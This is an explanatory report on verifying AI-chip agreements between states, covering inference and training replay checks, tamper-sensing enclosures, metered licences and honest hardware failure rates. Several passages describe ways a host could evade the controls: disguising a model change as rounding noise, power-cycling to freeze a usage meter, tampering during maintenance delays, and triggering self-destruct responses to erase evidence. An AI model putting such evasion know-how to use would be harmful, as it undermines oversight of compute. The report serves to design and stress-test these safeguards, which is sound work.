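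These differences can grow because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most likely token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeat runs differed from the first.

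Comparing hashes cannot distinguish rounding error from a change of model, because a difference in even the last digit changes the whole hash. Someone could therefore run a different model and blame the mismatch on rounding.

### Thresholds for rounding noise

One solution is to measure how much honest runs differ and reject only larger differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer every 32 tokens, since rounding affects large values least. Each record takes up 258 bytes. The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares the values.

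Computers store each value as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In the common bf16 format, a record fails if more than 38 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas of values with matching exponents differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8, on a scale of 128.

In tests with several GPUs and software setups, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or number format, and no honest run failed. But Ong and colleagues chose the error limits after looking at the errors in their own experiments, so these results are weaker evidence for hardware they did not test. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how TOPLOC was used in practice to check work from untrusted computers that helped train a model.

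Karvonen and colleagues compare the tokens instead. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but if the host and verifier use the same random seed, a rerun produces the same token more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the method scores how far the host's token fell short of the rerun's. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs on trusted hardware.

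Performance was measured at a false alarm rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, the method was almost perfect at detecting a host that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, which saves computing power that a cheat could use for something else. A smaller change, compressing only the model's working memory of the text, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of the method, which compares compressed internal values, detected the 4-bit weights with just two tokens, but it requires the host to save extra data.

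The results were worse when the verifier had to accept a wider range of honest hardware. For one model, the standard score then missed a slight increase in randomness and a bug that affected 1% of tokens, though it detected both when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the host. One common software package caused honest differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. The parties to an agreement would also have to decide whether to exclude such software, and a host would have an incentive to get the noisiest software approved.

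*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found the same trade-off in compressed model files, where different compilers can produce slightly different weights. Its tests could distinguish these harmless differences from randomly placed tampering only if the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights. This minimum rose as the verifier accepted more compilers and settings, and the tests did not detect a targeted edit. None of the 198 published models in the study came with a record of its build environment, so a verifier would have to ask for one in advance.

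Other methods differ in how they handle the noise. *IMMACULATE* (2026) collects differences over many requests and examines their distribution, so no single answer has to match. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each mathematical operation. If results differ by more than the tolerance, a step-by-step procedure narrows the dispute to one operation, which a referee can check. That would give investigators a specific operation to examine, unlike an average over thousands of tokens.

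### Exact reruns of inference

Cankaya argues that a verifier need not tolerate this noise. With unmodified software, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, the AI model's weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size all stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes during operation, so the host would have to record one extra whole number per step.

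The exceptions were a few routines in which many processing units add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these routines only in some compressed models, and replacing the routine solved the problem in one of those models. A similar routine may explain the four mismatches in *Seal, Then Sample*, which attributes them to the order of operations on the GPU but does not identify the routine.

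The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test on part of a small language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces GPU calculations on an ordinary processor.

Other designs prevent the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the software so that all honest reruns are identical. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers and obtained the same output hash on two types of processor.

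Cankaya writes that with the right records, the host no longer has "plausible deniability in output numerics", and the check becomes a simple pass or fail. The host can then no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, but the records could still contain mistakes. Suppose the host recorded a batch of seven requests, and the numbers match only if the verifier assumes eight. Investigators would then know to check whether the logging software miscounted or the host ran an undeclared eighth request.

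However, a hidden request will not always be detectable. In Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical numbers, and batch size stopped affecting the numbers when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues are less optimistic about exact matching and expect statistical methods to remain necessary, because companies use many kinds of chips and software. This is a good argument for the commercial market, where a customer cannot make a cloud company record its batch sizes. A treaty could require those records, so exact reruns look more realistic under a treaty.

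### Training is harder to replay

A verifier can check a training run by rerunning short stretches of it. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that takes snapshots of its memory at random times and stores their hashes. At an audit, the developer hands over the snapshots with the code and data that led from one to the next, and the verifier can rerun the steps in between. Repeating the whole run from a new random start would not verify the original run, because two honest runs will produce different and equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains.

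Researchers disagree about whether such a rerun should match exactly. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider exact replay difficult to deploy because training software is heavily optimised and chips differ. They instead compare gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the model, and allow differences as large as those that honest runs produce on various GPUs.

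This tolerance rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest checks when the training setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when reused with other data, settings or GPUs. It caught every form of cheating tested, including skipped data and lower precision, and added 14.3% in computing overhead. The tests covered further training of existing models, not training from scratch.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) showed in *OPEN-1B* that exact replay is possible for training from scratch. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can rerun any step on a different type of processor and get exactly the same bits. They did this by fixing the order of the additions and of the training data. They argue that statistical checks can miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because a few training examples are enough to create one. But their training ran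 several times slower than a standard baseline, which few companies would accept.

Part of that slowdown probably comes from making Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors all give the same answer. A verifier that installed the same chip model as the host in the evaluation environment would not need results to match across different chips. Cankaya tested only inference, but notes that some training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order and that leading developers already prefer alternatives with a fixed order. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that its fixed-order routines are only slightly slower.

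Exact replay of training may therefore take less compute than OPEN-1B suggests, but a model with 1.6 billion parameters is weak evidence about training runs on tens of thousands of chips. An agreement that limited such runs in the near future would probably have to use tolerances, and honest hosts would sometimes fail a check.

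## Broken seals, triggered enclosures and chips that lock themselves

The records described so far depend on keys and meters inside hardware that the host owns. Seals and enclosures should reveal or prevent tampering with those keys and meters, but they also raise false alarms, and some respond to an alarm by wiping or destroying the chip they protect.

### How an enclosure senses a break-in

A passive seal is a wire loop, sticker or coating that is very hard to open and close again without leaving a mark. It has no power supply and sends no signal, so a flat battery or a software bug cannot affect it. An inspector checks it on the next visit, usually against a photograph taken when it was fitted. Seals can also break by accident: a trolley can hit one, glue can fail after two years in a hot server aisle, and a technician replacing a cable may cut the wrong seal. An inspector cannot tell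 from the broken seal alone when or why it broke. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with round-the-clock cameras, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials, and the footage could at least show when a seal broke. An intact seal does not rule out tampering, because some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, though Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

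Electronic enclosures detect a break-in as it happens. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the enclosure around IBM's 4765 hardware security module. A plastic envelope around the circuit board contains four layers of conductive tracks in a winding pattern that leaves no visible gaps. A circuit inside constantly measures their resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance jumps and the module erases its keys. Other enclosures measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring tracks to hold an electric charge. Capacitance depends on the tracks' shape and spacing, so it can change even if the drill only shaves a track.

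Heat, moisture and wear affect the same measurements that tampering does. A track that cracks after years of heating and cooling looks the same as one cut by a drill. The circuit also has to monitor the module while it is unplugged, which requires a battery (HP's Atalla module has ten). The keys are stored in memory that needs power, so they are lost when the battery runs flat.

The battery keeps the sensors running from the factory onwards, including during shipping, when heat and vibration often exceed what the module will meet in use. Immler and colleagues write that this makes false alarms more likely, and that these modules therefore usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

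Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is awkward. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) instead puts two antennas inside the case, one to transmit and one to receive. The radio waves bounce off the surfaces inside, so the received signal depends on where everything is, and even a thin metal needle changes it. The system takes an initial reference measurement while the server is known to be intact, and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold. Fans also change the signal, as do parts that expand when the processor heats up. Staat and colleagues expect shipping and ageing to change it further but did not test either.

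The remaining method needs no battery, because the device derives its key from the enclosure. Immler and colleagues built a cover with small manufacturing differences in capacitance that distinguish it from every other cover and are enough to generate a cryptographic key. This is a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The device stores no key while it is off. When it starts, it measures the cover, computes the key and decrypts its data. If someone has drilled through the cover in the meantime, the device computes the wrong key and can't decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne warn that computing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure would also need active sensors.

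Such enclosures are sensitive to their environment and to ageing, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), the summary of a talk by a researcher in the field. Error correction compensates for small shifts in the measurements. But *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* points out that the same correction also acts on changes caused by drilling, and if it removes them, the enclosure fails to detect the attack.

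When the cause is unclear, a PUF can be measured again. If heat shifted the measurements, the right key should return once the cover cools, whereas the damage from a drilled hole is permanent. A battery-backed module can't be rechecked this way because it has already erased its keys.

### Fewer missed attacks, more false alarms

The threshold determines how large a change must be to trigger the sensor's alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in a desktop computer. A robot pushed a 0.3 mm thick needle through 250 holes in the lid, with a fan inside the case either off or on. The computer also contained a panel of 64 small reflectors, which software can switch to change the path of the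 radio waves. Tuning the panel meant searching for a setting in which the fan barely disturbed the signal.

| Set-up | False alarms (share of measurements) | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, panel tuned, same threshold | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, panel tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

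With an ordinary fan running, the untuned sensor either raised an alarm most of the time or missed three-quarters of the insertions. Tuning solved most of the problem, but even the 2.4% alarm rate in the fourth row would be far too high in practice. Staat and colleagues' main instrument took about four measurements a second, so it would raise an alarm roughly every ten seconds. The operator would have to reset the threshold and accept missing nearly a quarter of the insertions.

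Shaygan Tabar and colleagues got these figures using a narrow band of radio frequencies, to avoid interfering with other radio users. In another test, they used a band 350 times as wide and detected every insertion.

Staat and colleagues also used a wide band, and got better results under harder conditions. Their server ran for ten days while its workload varied between idle and full. With no false alarms, the sensor detected a needle in 114 to 116 of 117 holes. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it in 90 to 108. But their needle was 1 mm thick and went in twice as far, and the experiment left out a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. Some holes remained harder to monitor than others throughout the test. An attacker who found such a weak spot on a practice server could use it on every server of that model.

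The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare, because Staat and colleagues set the threshold afterwards, at a level that produced none. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, ten days would be too short to show this. A server that averaged 100 false alarms a year would still have a 6% chance of raising none in ten days.

Hardware security modules have used tamper sensors for decades, so their history should be a better guide. But there seems to be no public count of how many have erased their keys without an attack. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues attribute the general lack of information to company secrecy and sensitive uses. The available evidence is indirect. People pay for gel packs and priority shipping to prevent false alarms in transit, which suggests that such alarms do happen.

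Academic research has not filled the gap. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed circuit board attacks and defences in *SoK*, and knew of no comprehensive study of how the environment and manufacturing variation affect tamper detection. Researchers mostly report which test attacks a sensor caught, and most choose different attacks. Harrison and colleagues want them to report the probability of detecting a given attack instead. For a treaty, researchers would also need to report the false alarm rate, which makers of security modules could probably estimate today from warranty returns.

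### A thousand false alarms a year

Even if each enclosure averaged only one false alarm per century, a far lower rate than any of these experiments could demonstrate, 100,000 enclosures would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. A 90-day training run that used all of them would have about 250.

O'Gara and colleagues single out tamper-responsive enclosures as a source of false alerts that could interfere with training. The harm from a false alert depends on how the enclosure responds. If it only sends a message, the run can continue while someone investigates. If it erases the chip's keys, the chip drops out of the run, and the operator has to replace it or continue without it.

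Testing for such a low rate is feasible but slow. To be 95% sure that a design raises no more than one false alarm per enclosure per century, testers would have to run about 300 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. That test would still miss a battery that fades in its fifth year.

The arithmetic also assumes that the alarms are independent, and some will not be. Immler and colleagues found only one apparent difference between two versions of HP's module with different security ratings: the higher-rated one also erases its keys when the temperature leaves a certain range. The rule is meant to stop attackers from using heat or cold, but it also adds a possible cause of false alarms. IBM specified its 4765 for only 10 to 35°C. If a data hall held 5,000 enclosures with a similar rule and its cooling failed, they could all erase their keys within an hour. Investigators could easily identify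 the cause from the building's temperature records, but the host would still have lost 5,000 chips.

Somebody could also trigger the tamper response on purpose. A third country could jam the radio sensor to shut down a rival's data centre or make the host look guilty. Staat and colleagues argue that an attacker gains nothing by jamming the sensor, since that triggers the tamper response too, but this is true of a thief who wants the keys and not of a country that wants the shutdown or the blame.

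### Responses that destroy the evidence

Erasing keys is the mildest of the automatic responses. Designers can build a chip that needs a key before it will start, so that deleting the key disables it. Other proposals damage the chip itself:

- **Fuses.** The chip burns out connections that hold settings it needs to work. Petrie and Aarne also describe antifuses, which start out disconnected and join permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. Designers could spread millions of them through a chip, but only if they plan for this from the beginning.
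- **Voltage.** A large capacitor charges during normal operation and discharges into critical components when a sensor detects a break-in. Engineers could add this to existing designs without changing the main chip.
- **Heat or chemicals.** An electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface. O'Gara and colleagues also mention acid and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

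Such drastic measures make sense because, although erasing keys protects secrets, a host that wants to train a forbidden model may only need the chip to run. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that cannot decrypt its firmware once its enclosure is damaged. A single leaked copy of the firmware would get every such chip running again. Merely pausing the chip would be weaker still, because an intruder already inside the enclosure could keep looking for the keys.

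These responses also destroy evidence. If an enclosure burns out its chip with nanothermite, investigators would want to know whether the mesh reading jumped in a millisecond, as it would if a drill cut a track, or drifted for weeks, as it might with corrosion. They would also look for probe marks on the chip. The nanothermite could destroy the marks, and the sensor readings too if the chip stored them. Erasing the keys leaves the silicon intact for a laboratory to examine, but the chip can no longer sign its last readings, so the verifier has only the host's word that a log is genuine. Blown fuses leave most of the chip to examine, but nobody can switch it on to test whether it still works properly.

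This helps a host whose tampering fails. If it drills into an enclosure and sets off the nanothermite, it loses the chip, but the reaction also destroys most of the evidence of what it did. It could practise on a few dozen chips a year and report each one as a false alarm.

Sending the readings out beforehand would save some of the evidence. If each chip's regular "all OK" message included the latest readings from the mesh and the thermometer, the verifier would have a signed history up to the last few seconds. The host might object, because a chip's temperature reveals how hard it is working. The chip could instead send a cryptographic commitment to the readings, which the host would hand over after an alarm.

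Tamper-evident enclosures avoid the problem because they leave the keys, the data and the damage in place. Petrie and Aarne expect them to be faster and simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. But inspectors discover tampering only at their next visit. If they come every three months, a host that opens an enclosure the day after a visit can use the altered chips for almost three months.

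Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the rule. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for checking how chips were used, as long as nobody could tamper with many of them undetected. They want a tamper response for guarantees about future use, because an open adversary does not mind leaving traces. Tamper-evident enclosures look like the better choice for an agreement between states that want to stay in it, because they deter the covert adversary and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of the loss of a chip.

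### Licences that run out

A chip with a metered licence can also stop working while its enclosure is intact. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the chip accepts a licence only if it passes three checks. The issuer's signature must match a public key in memory that nobody can modify, the device identity must be the chip's own, and the licence number, which rises with each new licence, must not be lower than the last one used. A meter then counts clock cycles, which roughly track the number of operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip throttles itself, for example by limiting memory transfers.

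Most of the parts involved can fail in two directions. One locks an honest chip, and the other gives the host free computation.

| Part | Fault that locks an honest chip | Fault that gives free computation |
|---|---|---|
| Licence counter | Stored number jumps up, so the chip rejects new licences | Stored number drops, so the chip accepts old licences again |
| Meter | Counts too fast | Stops, or loses part of its count in a power cut |
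| Clock | Jumps ahead, so a valid licence seems to have expired | Falls back, so an expired licence seems valid |
| Delivery | Licence arrives late | Issuer sends too large an allowance |

A single flipped bit can cause either counter fault. Suppose the last licence was number 37, which is 100101 in binary. If the bit worth 1,024 flips from 0 to 1, the stored number becomes 1,061, and the chip rejects number 38 and the thousand after it. If the bit worth 32 flips from 1 to 0, the stored number becomes 5, and the host can reuse more than thirty old licences. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting with fuses, burning one for each licence. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the count should never fall. This works because a chip will need relatively few licences.

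The meter counts far too quickly to record each step in fuses. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but writing to it is slow and wears it out, so the meter can't save every step there either. O'Gara and colleagues propose saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough energy for one more save if the power fails. If the capacitor has failed, each power cut loses up to an hour of the count. An honest host whose chip loses power a few times a year gains almost nothing from this. But a host that knew about the failed capacitor could cut the power every 59 minutes, and the saved count would never rise.

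Alternatively, the chip could add an hour to its count every time it starts, which closes the loophole but penalises legitimate restarts. A chip that restarted three times a day would lose about an hour and a half of its allowance each day, or 6%. A better way to catch a faulty meter is to compare it with a second one. If the count of clock cycles stands still while the chip draws full power, one of the two readings is wrong.

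Without a clock, a host could stockpile licences and use them all at once. But the clock has to keep running when the chip is unplugged, so it needs a battery. When the battery dies, many clocks return to a default date years in the past. If the chip accepts that date, it may accept an expired licence. Otherwise it has to lock. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that the chip could delete its private keys if the sensors that calibrate the clock report an anomaly. A broken thermometer could then make an honest host's chip delete the keys that identify it.

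Late renewals may be the most common problem because there would be so many renewals. If 100,000 chips each need a licence a month, the issuer has to deliver 1.2 million a year. If one in 10,000 arrives late, 120 chips lock each year even though their owners have broken no rules. Annual licences would cut this to ten, but a smuggled chip could then run for up to a year before it stopped. The issuer could also delay a licence on purpose and blame a server fault. O'Gara and colleagues raise the idea of several parties issuing licences together, which would keep one government from granting itself unlimited computation. But if every party had to sign, any of them could lock the chips by not signing.

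### Failing locked or failing open

A chip that cannot read its counter or rely on its clock must either fail locked, meaning it stops until someone fixes the problem, or fail open, meaning it keeps running without a working limit.

The choice affects how suspicious a failure is. If chips fail locked, a fault costs the host money, so the host has little reason to stage one. A locked chip is then more likely to result from an accident, or from an act by the issuer or a saboteur, than from cheating by the host. If chips fail open, every fault benefits the host, so the verifier has good reason to doubt all of them.

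Failing locked is therefore clearly better for the verifier, but the drawbacks all fall on the host, which also has to trust that nobody else can trigger the lock. A government that relied on its chips for hospitals or defence might refuse to sign an agreement under which a bug in a rival's licence server could switch them off.

A short grace period would be a reasonable compromise for licence faults. Suppose a chip with a fault may run for three more days, at most once a year. With 1,000 faults a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips, the unmetered time would be 3,000 chip-days, or about eight chips running all year. Even if the host faked a fault on every chip, it would gain only 0.8% of the fleet's yearly capacity. The chip would have to record the grace period somewhere other than in the counter that failed, or the host could claim it repeatedly.

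The same compromise would be dangerous for an enclosure alarm, because it would give someone who has already drilled through the mesh three days to search for a key.

### One chip or a whole rack

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or, at the extreme, a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne write that larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. Fewer of them are needed, so there are fewer that can raise false alarms. But each alarm affects more chips, and an attacker who defeats one enclosure reaches everything inside it.

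The bigger problem is repairs. If 2% of chips need repair each year, an enclosure with one chip has a 2% chance of needing to be opened for this reason. The chance rises to 15% with eight chips and 77% with a rack of 72. Faulty cables, fans and pumps would push it higher. Most broken seals on racks would then be the result of repairs, which would give good cover to anyone tampering with the chips.

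One way around this is to put spare chips in the enclosure and leave the broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be simpler in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and a dead one disrupts traffic between neighbouring chips. The host would have to buy expensive AI chips that sit idle until others fail.

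The enclosure also has to let heat out, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200 chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor checking the foam's shape. Dust in the foam might change the sensor's reading, and cleaning the foam certainly could. For liquid cooling, they propose a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. Technicians could then service the outer loop without opening the enclosure, but they would still have to break into it to fix a leak in the inner loop.

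Repairs can break seals and also cause lockouts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that a chip refuses to work with parts whose identifiers it does not recognise. This would stop a host from reassembling chips into a forbidden machine, but it would also lock a server after an honest technician replaced a faulty part, until someone authorised the new one.

The enclosure has to be set up again after each repair, because a radio sensor needs a new reference measurement and a new cover produces a new key. Both sides would have to watch this setup. If the host had hidden a probe inside during the repair, the new reference would include the probe, and the sensor would treat it as normal. Staat and colleagues raise a similar concern that gradually updating the reference to allow for ageing could create new ways to attack the sensor.

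Technicians also need a way to open the enclosure without triggering its response. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building the power supply from several layers of batteries. When someone removes the outer batteries, the inner ones trigger the response only after a delay long enough for maintenance. A host would know the length of the delay and could tamper during it, so an inspector, or at least a camera, should be present whenever the outer batteries are removed.

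## How often honest hardware fails

The false alarm rates used so far, such as one per enclosure per century, were assumptions. Several companies and universities have published measured failure rates for the chips, cables and servers that the mechanisms depend on.

### Defects that escape factory tests

Chip makers test every chip before they sell it, but usually for only a few minutes because longer tests cost too much. Some defective chips pass, including some whose defects cause no errors until after months or years of use.

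*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres need replacing during their lifetime because of a manufacturing defect that the factory tests missed. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. The estimate excludes replacements for other reasons, such as design bugs, so the total replacement rate is higher.

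About 1,000 of the million cause silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message). The number ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Some of that spread comes from the measurement, because older platforms had been in use longer and Google had better tests for some platforms than for others. Mitra and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds. They found no real improvement in recent generations, even though manufacturers now test more.

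If a host and verifier tested every chip again together on arrival, they would still miss most of the defective ones. On one widely used server platform, Google found only 12% of the machines with defective chips through tests before they went into use. Later tests, run in idle moments or during repairs, found 29%. Google found another 49% by following up suspicious events such as crashes, and the last 10% through checks built into important software.

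### A fleet of one million chips

Google also measured how often defective AI chips give wrong outputs. It added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. Chips already known to be defective gave a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,090 hours.

In a fleet of one million chips, about 1,000 would corrupt data silently, so the expected number of wrong results is

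1,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 1,090 hours ≈ 22 a day.

The lowest of the 11 platform figures would give 7 errors a day, and the highest would give 41. A verifier that reran a random 1% of the work would find one of these errors every four or five days, even though the host had done nothing wrong.

This calculation treats a median as an average, so the true total could be much higher if a few chips make far more errors than the rest. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect this. The researchers trained the same model on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In one type of calculation, about 3% of values were wrong on the worst server and fewer than one in 100 trillion on the mildest. Three servers made no errors in that experiment. However, operators remove defective chips when they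 find them, so the 1,000 would not all be running at the same time.

Mitra and colleagues found that defective chips cause errors much more often than radiation does, and that the same chips keep making errors, though not every time. So a verifier can test the claim that a defective chip caused an error more easily than the claim that a cosmic ray did.

### Failure rates in whole clusters

If a network link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, a network of 100,000 links has a failure about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

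The newest figures from a very large cluster come from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware caused 78% of them, and memory was the most common cause. With 100,000 GPUs, there was a failure every 18 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, the smaller cluster's rate would predict a failure only every 50 minutes. Either the larger cluster was less reliable per server or Meta counted more kinds of failure there.

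Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of newer chips, 504 Nvidia B200s in 63 servers. Over 55 days in late 2025, the cluster had 21 failures. Faulty GPU hardware caused 13, four were servers that had become slow, and the operators never found the cause of the other four. The unexplained share was 19%, compared with 1% at Meta. With only 21 failures, that percentage is very uncertain, but an honest host may be unable to explain some of its failures.

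*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 855 days of error logs from Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, so each was down for about seven minutes a day on average. NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, had an error somewhere in the system every 6.9 hours. About a third of the jobs affected by an NVLink error still finished, probably because NVLink detects damaged messages and resends them.

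At 99.5% availability, about 500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would be down at any moment. If each chip had to send a regular "all OK" message, the verifier would always be missing about 500 messages.

The table puts the clusters on a common scale, assuming eight GPUs per server at Meta. The Llama 3 figure is based on 419 interruptions in 54 days, which Lablup quotes from Meta.

| Cluster | Event counted | Events per 1,000 servers per day |
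|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | Interruption of the training job | 3.8 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of the training job | 2.3 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | Failed or slow server | 6.1 |
| Delta, 1,168 GPUs | Serious GPU error in the log | 358 |

Delta's rate is about 150 times that of Meta's newer cluster, but its hardware was probably not 150 times worse. Cui and colleagues counted errors in the logs, including many that a job can survive and some caused by bugs in users' programs, whereas Meta counted only the events that stopped its training job. If an agreement referred to a "normal failure rate" without defining a failure, the parties could disagree about that rate by a factor of 150.

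*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, a data centre with 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month. If the servers were sealed, many of those repairs would require breaking the seal.

### Why failures come in clusters

Published data show that failures can cluster on a few machines. This contradicts the simplest model, which assumes that failures are independent and equally likely on every machine. Meta's training job had 37 interruptions from silent data corruption and other numerical errors, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. If each interruption had hit a random server out of about 4,000, there would be an 85% chance that no server was hit twice.

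Problems were also concentrated in a few machines on the other clusters. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though some of those decisions were precautionary. When Cui and colleagues left out the worst GPUs for each type of error, the average time between errors on a Delta server rose from 67 to 190 hours.

Conditions inside the data centre can also make errors bunch in time. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain that a partly degraded transistor or wire can delay a signal slightly. The signal usually still arrives before the chip reads it, but at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads it arrives too late and the chip reads the wrong value. A cooling problem could therefore trigger errors in many chips with this kind of damage within the same hour. Ma and colleagues saw errors arrive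 in bursts, with none for most of the training time. On the two worst servers, errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a job puts more load on the system.

A software bug can make identical parts fail in the same way. A firmware bug at Meta made solid-state drives stop accepting new data. If hosts stored their usage logs on such drives, one bug could cause gaps in the logs of many servers. A bad production batch would have a similar effect, since thousands of chips would have the same defect.

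Some failures affect a whole building. Delta had eight system-wide outages, and GPU errors caused none of them. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

Clustering makes days with many wrong results much more common. If the 22 wrong results a day in the example above are independent, a day with 40 or more should happen about once in eight years. If they come in bursts of ten, with an average of 2.2 bursts a day, the average is still 22, but nearly one day in five has 40 or more, and one day in nine has none. A verifier that assumed independence would treat an ordinary bad day as overwhelming evidence of cheating.

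### The outages of November 2026

Clusters of accidental failures can also look like an attack. Within about a week in November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency all had outages. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The timing led many people to suspect a cyberattack.

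The explanations given since then are more ordinary. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report most of them, and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the details for the FAA:

- **Microsoft** found a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
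- **The FAA** was replacing copper wires with optical fibre at a site in Arkansas, and the work flooded an older system with data.
- **JPMorgan Chase** blamed a software bug.
- **Apple** blamed an internal update.
- **The NSA** spoke only of "routine maintenance", according to Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and that some systems did not restart properly.

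AI tools had helped find the PHP flaws, and many organisations were rushing to fix them. Only the NSA outage has a specific public link to that rush, and a source confirmed that link in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). Clayton attributed the wider run of outages to many organisations upgrading at the same time.

The same thing could happen under an agreement on AI chips. If someone found a serious flaw in Nvidia's driver, every host would want to patch it that week, and attestations could start failing in many countries at once. The verifier could compare hosts. A jump in failures at all of them would be consistent with a bad patch, but a jump at only one would need another explanation. Looking for a recent change would not always reveal the cause, because Microsoft's faulty fix was several months old when it caused the outage.

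Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and that no state was behind them. This is probably right, since the organisations gave different causes and nobody has produced evidence of an attack. But the public has seen little of the underlying evidence, and Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". A rival government would have even less reason than the public to accept a statement from the government whose agencies had failed.

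### No rates for the mechanisms themselves

All these figures describe ordinary computing equipment. There seem to be no public failure rates for verification mechanisms across a large fleet. None of Meta's 16 interruption categories covers failed attestations, lost network-tap hashes or false enclosure alarms. Such failures might not appear in interruption data anyway, because training can continue without those mechanisms.

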